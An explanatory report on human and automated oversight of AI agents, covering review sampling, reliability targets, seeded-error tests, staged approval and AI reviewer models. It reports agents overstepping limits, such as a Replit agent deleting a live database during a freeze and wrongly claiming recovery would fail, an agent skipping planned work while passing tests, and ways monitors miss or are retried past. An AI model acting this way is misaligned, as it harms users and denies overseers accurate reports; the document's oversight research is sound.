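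The chance of catching an error also changes if reviewers sample whole tasks, which they may prefer because a single action is hard to judge out of context. Suppose the 10,000 actions come from 500 tasks of 20 actions each, and a reviewer reads 15 tasks, which is again 300 actions. If the ten overreach actions are in ten different tasks, the sample has a 26% chance of including at least one. If they are all in the same task, the chance is 3%. Errors may well cluster in one task, since an early mistake can affect many later steps, as in the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied. Reading whole tasks may still be worthwhile if it makes the reviewer much better at recognising errors.

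Random sampling is much better for estimating how often an agent overreaches than for stopping the overreach. A sample of 300 actions includes, on average, 0.3 of the week's ten overreach actions, so the company misses at least 97% of them on average, even if the reviewer is perfect.

### Choosing the riskier cases

Risk-weighted sampling directs more of the reviewer's time to actions that are more likely to be wrong or would do more harm. Suppose 500 of the agent's weekly actions are payments above €100, permanent deletions or emails to new recipients, and these include eight of the ten overreach actions. The overreach rate is then 1.6% in this group, compared with 0.02% among the other 9,500 actions. If all 300 checks come from the riskier group, the chance that they include at least one overreach action rises from 26% to 99%. If the reviewer recognises 40% of the overreach actions they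 check, the chance of catching at least one rises from 11% to 85%.

But the other two overreach actions then have no chance of review. The company also can't learn whether there are really only two, because it never checks the low-risk group. If it moves 50 of the 300 weekly checks to that group, the chance of including an overreach action from the high-risk group barely falls, to 98%. The 50 checks have only a 1% chance of including one from the low-risk group in any one week. Over a year they add up to 2,600 checks, and the chance rises to 42%. If all 2,600 find no overreach and the reviewer is reliable, the rule of three puts the overreach rate in that group below about 0.12%.

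A risk-weighted sample also gives a misleading overall rate unless someone corrects for the weighting. Suppose the reviewer finds four overreach actions in 250 high-risk checks and none in 50 low-risk ones. The raw rate is 4 in 300, or 1.3%, which is more than ten times the true one. The correct method weights each group's rate by its share of all actions:

*overall rate* = (0.05 × 4/250) + (0.95 × 0/50) = 0.08%

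*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) illustrates the same trade-off with a workload that is 95% routine, 3% borderline and 2% defective. A sample of 100 in those proportions contains two defects, so missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. In a sample with 40 items of each kind, missing one defect changes the rate by only 2.5 points, but the results need reweighting before they can describe the whole workload.

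The benefit depends on putting actions in the right group. A company that relied on a model's labels, like those in Yan's test, would put some dangerous tools in the low-risk group, where a reviewer would rarely check them.

### Waiting for a trigger

Triggered sampling selects a case in response to an event such as a customer complaint, an unusually large payment, a blocked request or a monitoring alert. It takes little of the reviewer's time, and the selected cases are more likely to contain a real problem. It can also cover events that nobody anticipated when dividing actions into risk groups.

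Reviewing only the runs that set off a trigger misses many failures. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues analysed, an agent, tool or other check flagged a deviation in only 31%. No response in any of the runs removed the error from the agent's working state, even when a deviation had been flagged.

Reviewers can't use triggered cases to estimate how often an agent goes wrong. A week with no complaints may mean that the agent behaved well, but it may also mean that customers didn't notice its mistakes or had little reason to report them, as when a customer receives two refunds for the same late parcel. Reviewers still need a small random sample to find out what the triggers miss.

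### How much review a reliability target requires

An agent's own confidence can also be used to decide which cases people review. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for calculating how much human review is needed. READY stands for Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment. To meet a company's reliability target, such as 76% of cases correct, the method looks for the cheapest rule for sending cases to people.

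The researchers tested 16 agent systems on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each agent gave a verdict and stated its confidence. Cases at or above a confidence threshold needed no review, and a person would decide the rest. If *c* is the share of cases accepted without review, *a* is the share of those that are correct, and *h* is the share of reviewed cases that people get right, then

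*reliability* = *ca* + (1 − *c*)*h*

The researchers chose each threshold using half of the cases and tested it on the other half. A system passed only if the lower end of a confidence interval met the target, so that a lucky result would not be enough. No people reviewed the cases, and the researchers instead assumed that reviewers would get 90% right.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate without review, at 72.8% and 72.5%. Meeting the 76% target required people to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Sonnet 5's confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. About 84% of its answers accepted without review were correct. With 90% accuracy for reviewed cases, its overall reliability was 0.704 × 0.84 + 0.296 × 0.90, or about 86%.

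That is well above the 76% target, which shows how rough such comparisons are. The researchers had added a five-point safety margin when choosing thresholds. An agent that states only a few levels of confidence also offers only a few possible thresholds, so the company may have to review more cases than it needs to. Gemini 3.1 Pro used five levels, and the only workable policy was to have people review every case. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend comparing systems over a range of targets. They plot the share of cases that need review against the reliability required, and call the curve the reliability-oversight frontier. With reviewers who are 90% accurate, every system needed people to review more than 90% of cases by the time the target reached 85%. No system could exceed 90% reliability, because the reviewers would be wrong in one case out of ten.

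The share of cases that people must review depends heavily on how good the reviewers are. The table shows the average across all 16 systems and 31 targets, and the results for the two similar systems at the 76% target.

| Assumed reviewer accuracy | Average share reviewed | Sonnet 5 at 76% | GPT-5.4 at 76% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76.3% | 41.6% | 68.8% |
| 85% | 65.1% | 29.6% | 49.9% |
| 90% | 53.0% | 29.6% | 39.2% |
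| 95% | 44.6% | 25.6% | 29.3% |
| 100% | 38.9% | 25.6% | 27.2% |

When reviewers are less accurate, the company has to send them more cases, because each review adds less reliability. At 80% accuracy, people had to review every case in 311 of the 496 combinations of system and target. The calculation treats accuracy as fixed, but a larger workload could make reviewers less accurate. They may also do worse on the cases they receive than on an ordinary selection, because these are the ones the agent found difficult.

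Stricter standards also increase the amount of review needed. The average share reviewed rose from 53.0% to 69.8% when the researchers counted a correct verdict as a failure if the agent had made a serious error in reaching it.

An agent's stated confidence is an imperfect trigger for human review. When agents judged a case medically ambiguous, they were right 34% of the time but stated an average confidence of 80%. A rule that sent every inconclusive verdict to a person, in addition to low-confidence cases, required slightly less review on average than confidence alone (48.9% against 53.0%). Confidence may be even less useful for the operations agent, which could pay three extra customers because it infers that the employee would want it to, and still report high confidence.

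### Measuring reviewers with seeded errors

READY can calculate the lowest reviewer accuracy at which a policy still meets its target. For the 76% target, this minimum was 67.7% for Sonnet 5 and 80.5% for GPT-5.4. A company can then measure whether its own reviewers are that accurate.

One way to measure how well reviewers catch faults is to hide known ones, called seeded errors, among real cases. In the United States, the Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray displays and records how often the screeners notice them. Clinical laboratories must process samples whose results the testers know but the laboratory doesn't. Pistillo and colleagues propose the same test for AI companies, in which testers would plant faults throughout the agents' work, such as a code change with a hidden entry point, and count how many get past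 both the automated monitors and the human reviewers.

A small test gives only a rough estimate of the share of errors a reviewer catches. If a reviewer catches four of ten seeded errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. If they catch 40 of 100, the range narrows to between 30% and 50%. By the rule of three, a reviewer who catches all of 30 seeded errors could still miss 10% of such errors in the long run.

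Once a company has a reasonable estimate of the share of errors its reviewers recognise, it can use that to correct other figures. Suppose reviewers find three overreach actions in 3,000 random checks, and they recognised 40% of the seeded errors. The best estimate of the overreach rate is then 3/(3,000 × 0.4), or 0.25%, rather than 0.1%.

The correction works only if the seeded errors resemble the real ones. An obviously fraudulent payment is easier to recognise than a refund sent to another customer with a similar complaint, so a test that uses obvious errors would overstate how much reviewers catch. People also behave differently when they suspect a test, as Pistillo and colleagues point out. Adding 100 seeded errors to the agent's 10,000 actions also makes errors 11 times as common, which should make reviewers somewhat more alert. This is useful while the seeding continues, but the measured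 rate may not apply once it stops. The company also has to ensure that seeded payments and deletions don't take effect if a reviewer approves them.

Pistillo and colleagues suggest using seeded errors to test decisions as well as actions, by giving decision-makers deliberately flawed proposals from agents and recording how many they reject. They cite a trial in which people's AI agents had secretly been told to favour one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. That figure would be more informative if we also knew what share of people would have chosen the same option without the agent.

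### Limiting load and holding cases back

The Gradient Institute prepared *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) for the Australian government. The framework lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures it examines. Oversight saturates when cases arrive faster than people can deal with them, as in the queue above.

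One safeguard is to limit how many cases a reviewer receives. If each case takes three minutes and the company wants the average wait to stay below about 12 minutes, the limit is 16 cases an hour. A sensible limit may be lower, because people also tire and grow used to what they see, as Anthropic's testers seemed to in longer sessions.

The limit helps only if the company has decided what happens to cases that arrive after it is reached. If the software approves them automatically, an agent can avoid review by producing enough requests. If they wait, the agent stops working on them, which is acceptable for most refunds but may not be for an urgent order. A company could let easily reversible actions go ahead and have the rest wait. It could also slow the agent down to a pace that people can keep up with.

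Another safeguard is to have people decide some cases without seeing the agent's answer. Each week, the company might give an employee 50 randomly chosen refund requests to decide this way. Comparing the employee's decisions with the agent's can reveal mistakes that don't show up in the agent's log, such as overlooking late orders from a warehouse it never searched. The agent's answer also can't sway the employee, who keeps practising the skill needed to review its other decisions. However, deciding a case from scratch usually takes longer than checking a proposed answer, and a third person has to settle disagreements because the employee may be the one who is wrong.

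A company can also reserve whole categories of decision for people, regardless of the agent's record. Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to publish a list of such decisions, which could include large training runs and the release of new models. They report that Anthropic is considering mandatory human approval for certain decisions but has not said which.

### How much people review at AI companies

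Some of the largest users of AI agents are the companies that build them, and their human reviewers see only a tiny share of what the agents do. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at any one time. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, as quoted by Pistillo and colleagues, automated monitors flag one or two in every thousand transcripts on the company's most-used internal platform, or about 100,000 a week. People review about 50 a week, according to Anthropic's August risk report.

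These figures imply a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people review one in every one to two million. Even among flagged transcripts, people review only one in 2,000. Pistillo and colleagues estimate from OpenAI's own reporting that between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of its internal coding agents' runs reach human review.

Neither company chooses these cases at random. Automated systems read far more than people do and pass on what looks most worrying, so the share of cases that people review does not measure the share of problems they find. The figures also cover only dedicated safety review. Employees see some of what their own agents do and may notice problems that never reach the safety team. Apollo Research uses the figures to argue that governments should require companies to disclose more about their oversight.

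Anthropic's monitoring is a large-scale example of risk-weighted sampling. The website ai.rud.is (2026), which examined the August risk report, lists how much of each kind of internal traffic the automated monitors read.

| Internal traffic | Share the monitors read |
|---|---|
| Responses with extended reasoning from common agent software | 100% |
| High-impact tool calls from common coding-agent software | 25% |
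| Other responses with extended reasoning that show signs of tool use | 5% |
| Other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently |

A single harmful exchange has a 1 in 500 chance of reaching even an automated monitor in the fourth row, and a 1 in 5,000 chance in the last row. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has expanded its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents.

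Published tests don't show how reliably the whole chain works. Anthropic says in its risk report that it had not extensively evaluated the steps in which AI models summarise flagged transcripts and people review them. OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work. Without tests of the whole chain, an outsider can't tell whether 50 reviews a week are enough. Those 50 may include nearly everything that matters if the filters are excellent, but if the filters are poor, even reviewing 500 of the cases they select may not help much.

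Fifty reviews a week would cover 0.5% of the operations agent's work, a much larger share. But if the company chose which actions to review at random, it would have only a 5% chance of reviewing any of the ten overreach actions.

### How late the review can be

Sampling also determines how soon people discover a recurring problem. Suppose the operations agent starts making ten improper refunds a week, and a reviewer checks 300 random actions each week and recognises 40% of the improper refunds among them. The reviewer has an 11% chance of catching one in any week, so the first catch takes about nine weeks on average. By then the agent has made about 90 improper refunds.

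Even when a monitor notices a problem, people may take time to act on it. Pistillo and colleagues divide the delay into the time from the action to the alert, from the alert to human review, and from the review to a fix. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Anthropic says people almost always review selected transcripts within a week.

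Problems that no monitor catches can go unnoticed for much longer. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic searched its records for Claude models that had reached the open internet. The company flagged 9.2 million of the transcripts for closer review and used its own models to help investigate. Even so, it found one January incident only in August.

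## Approving work in stages

Staging means dividing an agent's work so that people approve it at chosen points before its effects become final. Each approval covers something more definite than the whole task, and mistakes are easier to fix if the approver notices them early. Checking a sample of finished work may reveal a mistake only weeks later, which is too late if the agent has permanently deleted a file.

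### A bulk deletion from start to finish

Suppose an employee asks the operations agent to clear out supplier files that the company no longer needs. The employee and the agent agree that this means files in the supplier folder that are more than seven years old, except contracts still in force. The agent finds 2,400 files and also proposes emailing 40 suppliers about the clear-out. Twelve of the files are current contracts that someone saved in the wrong place.

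| Stage | What the approver sees | What they can check | What they cannot yet know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree the scope | The folder, the age limit and the exception | Whether this is what the company wants | Which files it covers |
| Approve the plan | How the agent will choose files, and its steps | Whether the method fits the scope | Whether the files are where the plan assumes |
| Dry run | A list of 2,400 files with dates and owners | Whether particular files belong on it | What else depends on those files |
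| Execute in isolation | A copy of the folder before and after | Whether the command removed only the listed files | How live systems will react |
| Hold outside effects | 40 draft emails | The recipients and wording | How suppliers will respond |
| Commit | The final list and any changes since the dry run | Whether it is still the list they approved | Problems that appear later |
| Keep a way back | The files in the trash for 30 days | Whether a few files restore properly | Who will need a file on day 31 |

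The scope correctly excludes the 12 contracts. Under the plan, the agent will skip a subfolder called "current contracts", which looks sensible unless the approver knows that some contracts are elsewhere. The mistake first becomes visible in the dry run, when the software lists what it would delete without deleting anything.

An approver can easily miss 12 contracts in a list of 2,400 files to be deleted. Reading the whole list at five seconds a line would take more than three hours, and a random check of 100 lines has only a 40% chance of including one of the contracts. Searching the list for the word "contract" takes seconds and may find all 12. The list should come from the software that will delete the files, because a summary by the agent, such as "2,400 outdated supplier files", would repeat the agent's mistake of including the contracts.

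The isolated run tests the command itself. Comparing the copy before and after might show, for example, that the command also removed folders it had emptied, but not that another program reads one of the files every month. To find that out, the company has to remove the files from the live folder, keep them recoverable, and see what stops working. A program that runs once a year could still fail after the 30 days end.

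### What developers do at each stage

Few people work through all these stages. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of oversight, based on interviews with 17 developers who regularly use coding agents.

Control in advance means setting limits and standing instructions before giving the agent a task. One developer kept a list of things the agent should never delete, while another had barely looked at the settings. In joint planning, the developer and the agent work out the approach together. Developers split large tasks into small pieces they could test separately, and sometimes wrote the crucial part of the code themselves to show the agent what they meant.

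Live monitoring means watching the agent work and stepping in when necessary. The developers rarely did this, perhaps because their tasks were small enough to check at the end. When they did step in, some found that correcting an agent midway didn't work and that they had to start again with a new instruction. Salerno and colleagues, by contrast, list live monitoring among the ways practitioners oversee agents. Both findings could be right if people seldom watch continuously but step in when they notice something.

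Developers talked most about the review they did after the agent had finished. It was repetitive, because each time the agent fixed a problem it might have changed something else, and they had to look through the code again.

Several developers saved time by treating the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done. One read the plan and the result and said, "I don't care what it does in between." Others relied on passing tests, skimmed the agent's summaries, or trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. The interviews cannot show how common the shortcuts are elsewhere, because all 17 developers were experienced users and 12 of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

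### Whether reviewing a plan helps

Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single actions, but the higher rejection rate does not show that they can tell a good plan from a bad one.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an agent built on GPT-3.5, which is now a very old model. The agent planned six everyday tasks and carried them out in a simulation. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct each action as it came, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

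Editing slightly lowered the average quality of the plans, from 3.8 out of 5 to between 3.6 and 3.7. Three of the six plans were already perfect, so changes could only make them worse. In an alarm-setting task, about 92% of those who left the perfect plan alone got the right result, compared with about 78% of those who could edit it.

Editing helped with one flawed plan, which was for two currency exchanges. The plan put both exchanges in a single step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it left one out. None of the 127 people who couldn't edit this plan got the right result, although about 84% of them had trusted it. Among those who could edit it, 10% to 13% got the right result.

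Involving people in planning did not make their trust more accurate either. In every group, trust matched the plan's quality about half the time. This measure is harsh because it counts trust in any imperfect plan as a mistake. For example, one imperfect plan for paying a credit card bill still led to the right result 78% of the time without any help.

Correcting individual actions helped when the agent had a real choice to make. In the travel task, the plan was fine but the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. Letting people correct its actions raised the success rate from 6% to 23% among those who had not edited the plan.

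A clearer plan may help people find more to question. In *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) built a review tool that separates a plan's assumptions from its decisions, gives the evidence for each assumption, and lets the reader comment on any part. Sixteen developers reviewed one plan with this tool and another with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex.

With the new tool, developers made 20 requests for tests or other evidence, compared with 6 in the ordinary mode. Review and revision, including the agent's revision time, averaged 18.0 minutes instead of 8.2. Developers also felt more in control and were more willing to let the agent proceed. They did not do significantly better on a three-question quiz about the code and the plan, but a quiz that short, with only 16 people, could easily miss a modest improvement.

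Felder and colleagues then had agents carry out all 32 plans without supervision, and checked whether they kept 51 commitments that the developers had added to the plans. The agents kept 42, with 31 of 33 kept using the new tool and 11 of 18 in the ordinary mode. But the commitments differed, and the new tool also told the agent to record evidence that it had met each criterion. One agent in the ordinary mode skipped the planned web and mobile changes but still passed all the researchers' tests of the requested behaviour, so a developer who relied on the plan and the test results would have thought the work was finished.

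*From Plan to Action* (Liu et al., 2026) examined 21,120 runs of a programming agent and found that a standard plan improved its results, but a poor plan was worse than none. An approver who lets a doubtful plan through to save time may therefore get worse work than if the agent had no plan. In the study, reminding the agent of the plan from time to time reduced violations.

### When to stop and check

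Checking after every step is tedious, but checking only at the end may mean redoing everything. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, treated this as a scheduling problem. They first watched eight people use agents. The participants usually checked the final result and, if it looked wrong, went back to the beginning to find the first bad step. They then corrected that step and waited for the agent to redo everything after it.

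A simplified version of the researchers' model shows the trade-off. Suppose a check takes *c* seconds, the agent makes an error on a small share *q* of steps, and each step takes *w* seconds to inspect and redo. With a check every *k* steps, an error costs about *kw*/2 seconds on average, so the expected extra time per step is

*c*/*k* + *qkw*/2

This is lowest when *k* = √(2*c*/*qw*). If a check takes 60 seconds, *w* is 30 seconds and the agent makes an error on 1% of steps, the person should check every 20 steps. If the error rate falls to a quarter of that, the best interval only doubles to 40 steps.

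In the full model, the error rate can vary from step to step. In one five-step example, the agent has a 70% chance of getting each of the first two steps right and at least an 85% chance on each of the others. Once a person has verified step 1, the model schedules checks after steps 2, 3 and 5.

Forty-eight people then tried both approaches on simulated shopping, image-editing and cooking-game tasks. They took an average of 229 seconds when they checked along the way, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds they took when they checked only at the end. Each check was also quicker because there was less to review, and 81% of participants preferred checking along the way.

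Most of the saving came in tasks where the agent made an error early, and there checks along the way cut the total time by about 29%. The checks cut the total time by about 2% for errors in the middle and increased it by 4.5% for late ones. The agent in these tests made errors on 7% to 12.5% of steps, so the saving would probably be smaller with a more reliable agent.

This supports checking the scope and plan of the file deletion early, before the agent builds on a misunderstanding. But the model includes only time, and a check just before permanent deletion may be worthwhile even if it slows the task. Suppose this check costs €8 of an employee's time, and there is a 1% chance that the list contains a file whose loss would cost €20,000. Without the check, the expected loss is €200, so the check covers its cost if it catches 4% of such mistakes. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks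 for high-stakes actions, however accurate people think the agent is.

### Tying approval to the exact action

Suppose the employee approves the list of files at 10:00, a colleague saves a newly signed contract over one of them at noon, and the agent deletes the files at 14:00. The overwritten file's name and location are still on the list, but the employee never agreed to delete the contract.

An EU payment regulation from 2018 deals with a similar problem. Its chapter *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication* requires payment companies to show the payer the amount and the payee, and to generate an authentication code specific to both. The company must check that the code it accepts matches the original payment. If someone changes the amount from €180 to €1,800 after the payer has agreed, the old code should not authorise the new payment. The European Banking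 Authority calls this dynamic linking.

*Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, describes an equivalent for agents. The agent prepares an exact proposal, and the software calculates a digital fingerprint from it, a code that changes if any detail changes. The person's approval applies only to that fingerprint, works once and, in the example given, expires after 15 minutes. Just before acting, the software checks that the conditions the person saw still hold. If they don't, it stops and prepares a new proposal. After acting, it records what changed, so people do not have to rely on the agent's account.

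For the deletion, the fingerprint would have to cover the location and contents of every file. Approval of "the clear-out" or of "2,400 files" would let the agent substitute other files. An exact list prevents this, but someone can validly approve the list without reading it. If the 12 contracts are on it, the software will delete them as approved.

Batch payments have the same problem. The code must be specific to the total amount and the payees, but someone who submitted a question to the European Banking Authority objected that it is impractical to make a payer aware of every payee in a large batch. Approvers of large batches need useful totals and a way to find unusual cases, as well as an exact list.

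### A freeze in words and a freeze in code

In July 2025, the technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a freeze, meaning that nothing in the live system should change, but the agent deleted the live database. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

The freeze was only an instruction in words, and the agent could still access the live database. According to UT Austin, the same credential worked on both the live database and the development database, where developers try things out. Nobody saw the exact command before it ran.

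A freeze enforced by software would have removed the agent's ability to write to the live database, or rejected every such request until a person lifted the freeze. It would have held even if the model failed to follow the instruction, whatever the reason. After the incident, Replit announced automatic separation of the development and live databases, better recovery and a mode in which the agent can only plan. SaaStr, Lemkin's company, lists the lack of such a mode among the original problems.

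The agent also told Lemkin that restoring the data would not work, but he later restored it. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already described how to return an app, including its database, to an earlier state. SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on recovery. A company should find out whether recovery works by trying it rather than by asking the agent.

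A freeze enforced in code blocks only the actions its rules cover. If auditors ask the company to keep all supplier files, an administrator could add a rule denying the delete command, but the operations agent might still delete files through a Python program. Removing delete permission from the agent's credential would block both routes. The freeze may also block an urgent and legitimate change, so the company has to decide who can lift it and for how long.

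### Effects that cannot be undone

A company can restore a file from the trash, but after it sends an email or tells a supplier something, it can at best send a correction. Reading a file can also have permanent effects. If the agent sends a confidential contract to an outside service for analysis, deleting the local copy does not bring the information back.

Magentic-UI, the web agent that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied, asks for approval before an irreversible action. UT Austin suggests requiring two people to approve destructive actions, while letting an agent make reversible changes to its own working files automatically. The same tool can be used for both kinds of action. For example, an agent can undo moving 2,400 files to the trash but can't undo emptying it.

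Holding back outside effects works best when no other step depends on them. The 40 emails to suppliers can stay in drafts until the deletion is complete. But if the agent needs to ask a supplier whether a contract is still in force, someone has to approve that email before the final list exists.

Undoing an action can also destroy good work. Replit's recovery feature discards every change made after the chosen point, including people's edits. If the company noticed the missing contracts three weeks later and restored the whole supplier folder, it would lose three weeks of other changes. Restoring the 12 files individually would avoid this. Before committing, an approver therefore needs to know how long recovery will remain possible and what else it would reverse.

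### Plans that change midway

Even a good plan may need to change once work begins. The agent might find that some files are locked, that a colleague has moved a folder, or that the dates on 300 files are wrong. If every small change requires a complete new review, approvers will be tempted to skim, but an approval that covers whatever the agent decides to do next does little to limit the agent.

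One solution is for the agent to ask for approval only of what the earlier approval didn't cover. If the list shrinks from 2,400 files to 2,388, the agent can normally continue, because the employee has already agreed to each remaining deletion. If the list gains five files, the employee should see those five. This doesn't work when the items depend on each other. For example, deleting an index but keeping the documents it lists could be worse than deleting both.

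A change of method needs a new review even if the list stays the same. Suppose the agent cannot delete the locked files with its normal credential and proposes to use an administrator's. The result would be what the employee approved, but the new method would give the agent much more power than the plan did.

### The cost of waiting

Every approval can leave the agent waiting in a queue. If the average wait is 27 minutes, as for the reviewer who was busy 90% of the time, four separate approvals add almost two hours. The company can avoid some of this delay by combining the scope and the plan into one approval and letting the isolated run start without a further approval.

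Waiting also makes the dry run less reliable. If people change one of the 2,400 files every hour on average, there is a 36% chance that at least one changes during a 27-minute wait. Software that rejects the whole list after any change would often make the employee start again. It could instead skip the changed files and delete the rest, so that it deletes only what was approved and the employee doesn't have to repeat the review.

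If the approver is away, the work should wait. UT Austin warns against treating an unavailable person as having given permission. For emergencies, the company can name a deputy or allow an override that requires stronger identification and a later review.

### Extending an agent's authority gradually

A company can also give the agent authority in stages over months. One participant in the checkpoint experiment compared the agent to an employee they didn't fully trust yet, whose intermediate work they would check until the employee had done the job correctly several times. The company might apply that idea to file deletion with levels like these.

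| Level | What the agent may do | Evidence needed to move up |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Propose files while employees make their own choices | Its lists match the right choices once someone has settled the disagreements |
| Approved runs | Move files to the trash after a person approves the exact list | Many separate runs without a serious error, and successful test restores |
| Limited release | Move files to the trash unprompted in two low-risk folders | Random checks find few errors over several months, including a year-end |
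| Wider release | Do the same in most folders, with a person approving permanent deletion | Continued checks, to keep this level |

In shadow running, the agent works on real cases but its decisions have no effect. Approvers can safely compare its choices with people's, but they cannot see how it would react to the results of its own actions, such as a deletion that fails halfway. A limited release lets them see this while restricting any damage to a few folders, customers or small payments.

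The company should count separate runs as well as files. If 3,000 deletions were independent and none was wrong, the company could be 95% confident that the error rate was below 0.1%. At that rate, a clear-out of 2,400 files would still include two or three wrong deletions on average, which may be acceptable while the files are in the trash. But one bad rule can affect hundreds of files at once, so 3,000 deletions from two runs are closer to two pieces of evidence than to 3,000.

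Checks can also become less frequent automatically. Zhou and colleagues suggest starting with an estimate of the agent's accuracy and updating it after each success or failure. If the starting estimate is equivalent to nine successes and one failure, the estimated accuracy is 90%. After 90 more successes without a failure, it rises to 99%, and their model schedules fewer checks.

An error that nobody notices counts as a success. If the agent is wrong on 10% of steps and the reviewer recognises 40% of those errors, the agent appears 96% accurate. The company then checks less, finds fewer errors and sees less reason to check. Planting errors deliberately would show how many the reviewer misses. People could also continue to decide some cases without seeing the agent's answer.

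The company should also be able to reduce the agent's authority easily, because a serious error, a new tool or a new model version can make the old record a poor guide to what the agent will do next. If the company has kept the cases from its shadow run, along with the right answers, it can test a new version on them before letting that version work on any files.

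## Letting another AI model review actions

Approval in stages still depends on people, who have time to check only a small share of an agent's actions. An automated reviewer can check far more. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) tested small models that score each action against a list of rules. One of them typically answered in 120 milliseconds and cost $0.46 per thousand requests. At that price, checking a week of the operations agent's actions would cost about $5, while people would need 500 hours to do it. It is harder to determine how often such a reviewer is wrong and whether it has the information it needs to be right.

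### How the two main products decide

Anthropic and OpenAI both place a second model between the agent and its actions, but they send it different things.

| | Anthropic's reviewer in Claude Code | OpenAI's reviewer in Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Which actions reach it | Most shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools, and file changes outside the working directory | Requests to leave the sandbox, reach a blocked network address, or use a tool that needs approval |
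| What it reads | The user's messages, the project's instruction file, and the agent's tool calls other than simple lookups | The user's messages, the agent's visible messages, and relevant tool calls with their results |
| What it does not read | The agent's explanations and the results of its tool calls | The agent's hidden reasoning |
| Repeated blocks that stop the agent | Three in a row, or 20 in a session | Three in a row, or ten of the last 50 reviews, while it works on one request |

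The difference in the first row affects whether the reviewer sees the operations agent's refunds. If an administrator has configured Codex to run the refund tool without approval, the reviewer never sees a refund. In Claude Code, a refund goes to the reviewer unless an allow rule covers it.

Anthropic's reviewer works in two stages. The model first makes a quick yes-or-no decision on whether to block the action, with an instruction to err towards blocking. If the decision is no, the action runs. If it is yes, the model receives the same material again with an instruction to reason carefully, and its second decision is final. Most actions pass the first stage and skip the slower reasoning.

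Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue the reviewer into a bad decision. It also withholds tool results, because a hostile web page or file could contain instructions aimed at the reviewer. In Anthropic's tests, including both made the reviewer worse at catching overreach. But without them the reviewer lacks some facts. If the agent proposes to cancel job 4172, for example, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found that number in a search of the user's own jobs or made it up. OpenAI accepts the risk of hostile instructions and lets its reviewer read tool results. Its reviewer can also look things up itself, though it rarely does.

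Both reviewers also have to judge whether the user authorised the action, which is harder than judging whether it is dangerous. Anthropic treats anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. It tells administrators that its rules then apply in a fixed order. Hard denials, such as the rule against sending company data outside, apply whatever the user says. A listed exception, or a user message that names the exact action, overrides a soft denial. For example, "Permanently delete supplier_2016.zip" would authorise the permanent deletion of that file only, and "Clean up the supplier folder" would not authorise any permanent deletion.

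The user can also forbid actions in conversation. If an employee writes "don't email suppliers until I've checked the drafts", the reviewer blocks the emails until the employee lifts the ban, even if the agent concludes that the employee has finished checking. But the reviewer rereads the conversation each time to find the ban, so the ban can be lost when the software condenses a long conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any ban that must always apply.

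Subordinate agents need extra checks because they get their instructions from the main agent, and a reviewer that sees only the subordinate's conversation would mistake those instructions for the user's. Claude Code therefore reviews the task when the main agent hands it over, then each action, then the whole record when the subordinate reports back. The actions have already happened by the last check, so a problem found then only adds a warning to the report.

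When an action is blocked, the agent is told why and instructed to find a safer approach, not another route to the same result. In OpenAI's internal use, the agent finds an acceptable alternative more than half the time. If the blocks continue, Claude Code goes back to asking the person, and Codex interrupts the agent's work. These limits matter because an agent that keeps trying has several chances to get a bad action past the reviewer. If a reviewer had a 17% chance of missing each bad action, independently of the others, at least one of three attempts would get through 43% of the time. Real attempts resemble one another, so the true figure is probably lower.

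### What the companies' tests found

Anthropic published error rates for its reviewer in March 2026. A month later, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reported error rates for OpenAI's reviewer.

| Test | Cases | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: real overreach by agents its staff were using | 52 | 83% |
| Anthropic: invented attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 94.3% |
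| Trębacz and colleagues: invented overreach | Not stated | 90.3% |
| Trębacz and colleagues: planted malicious instructions | Not stated | 99.3% |
| Trębacz and colleagues: runs from a difficult monitoring benchmark | Not stated | 96.1% |

The first row is the most informative because its cases are real. The miss rate is 17%, but with only 52 cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out overreach that nobody noticed. The company has also since moved its reviewer to a newer model.

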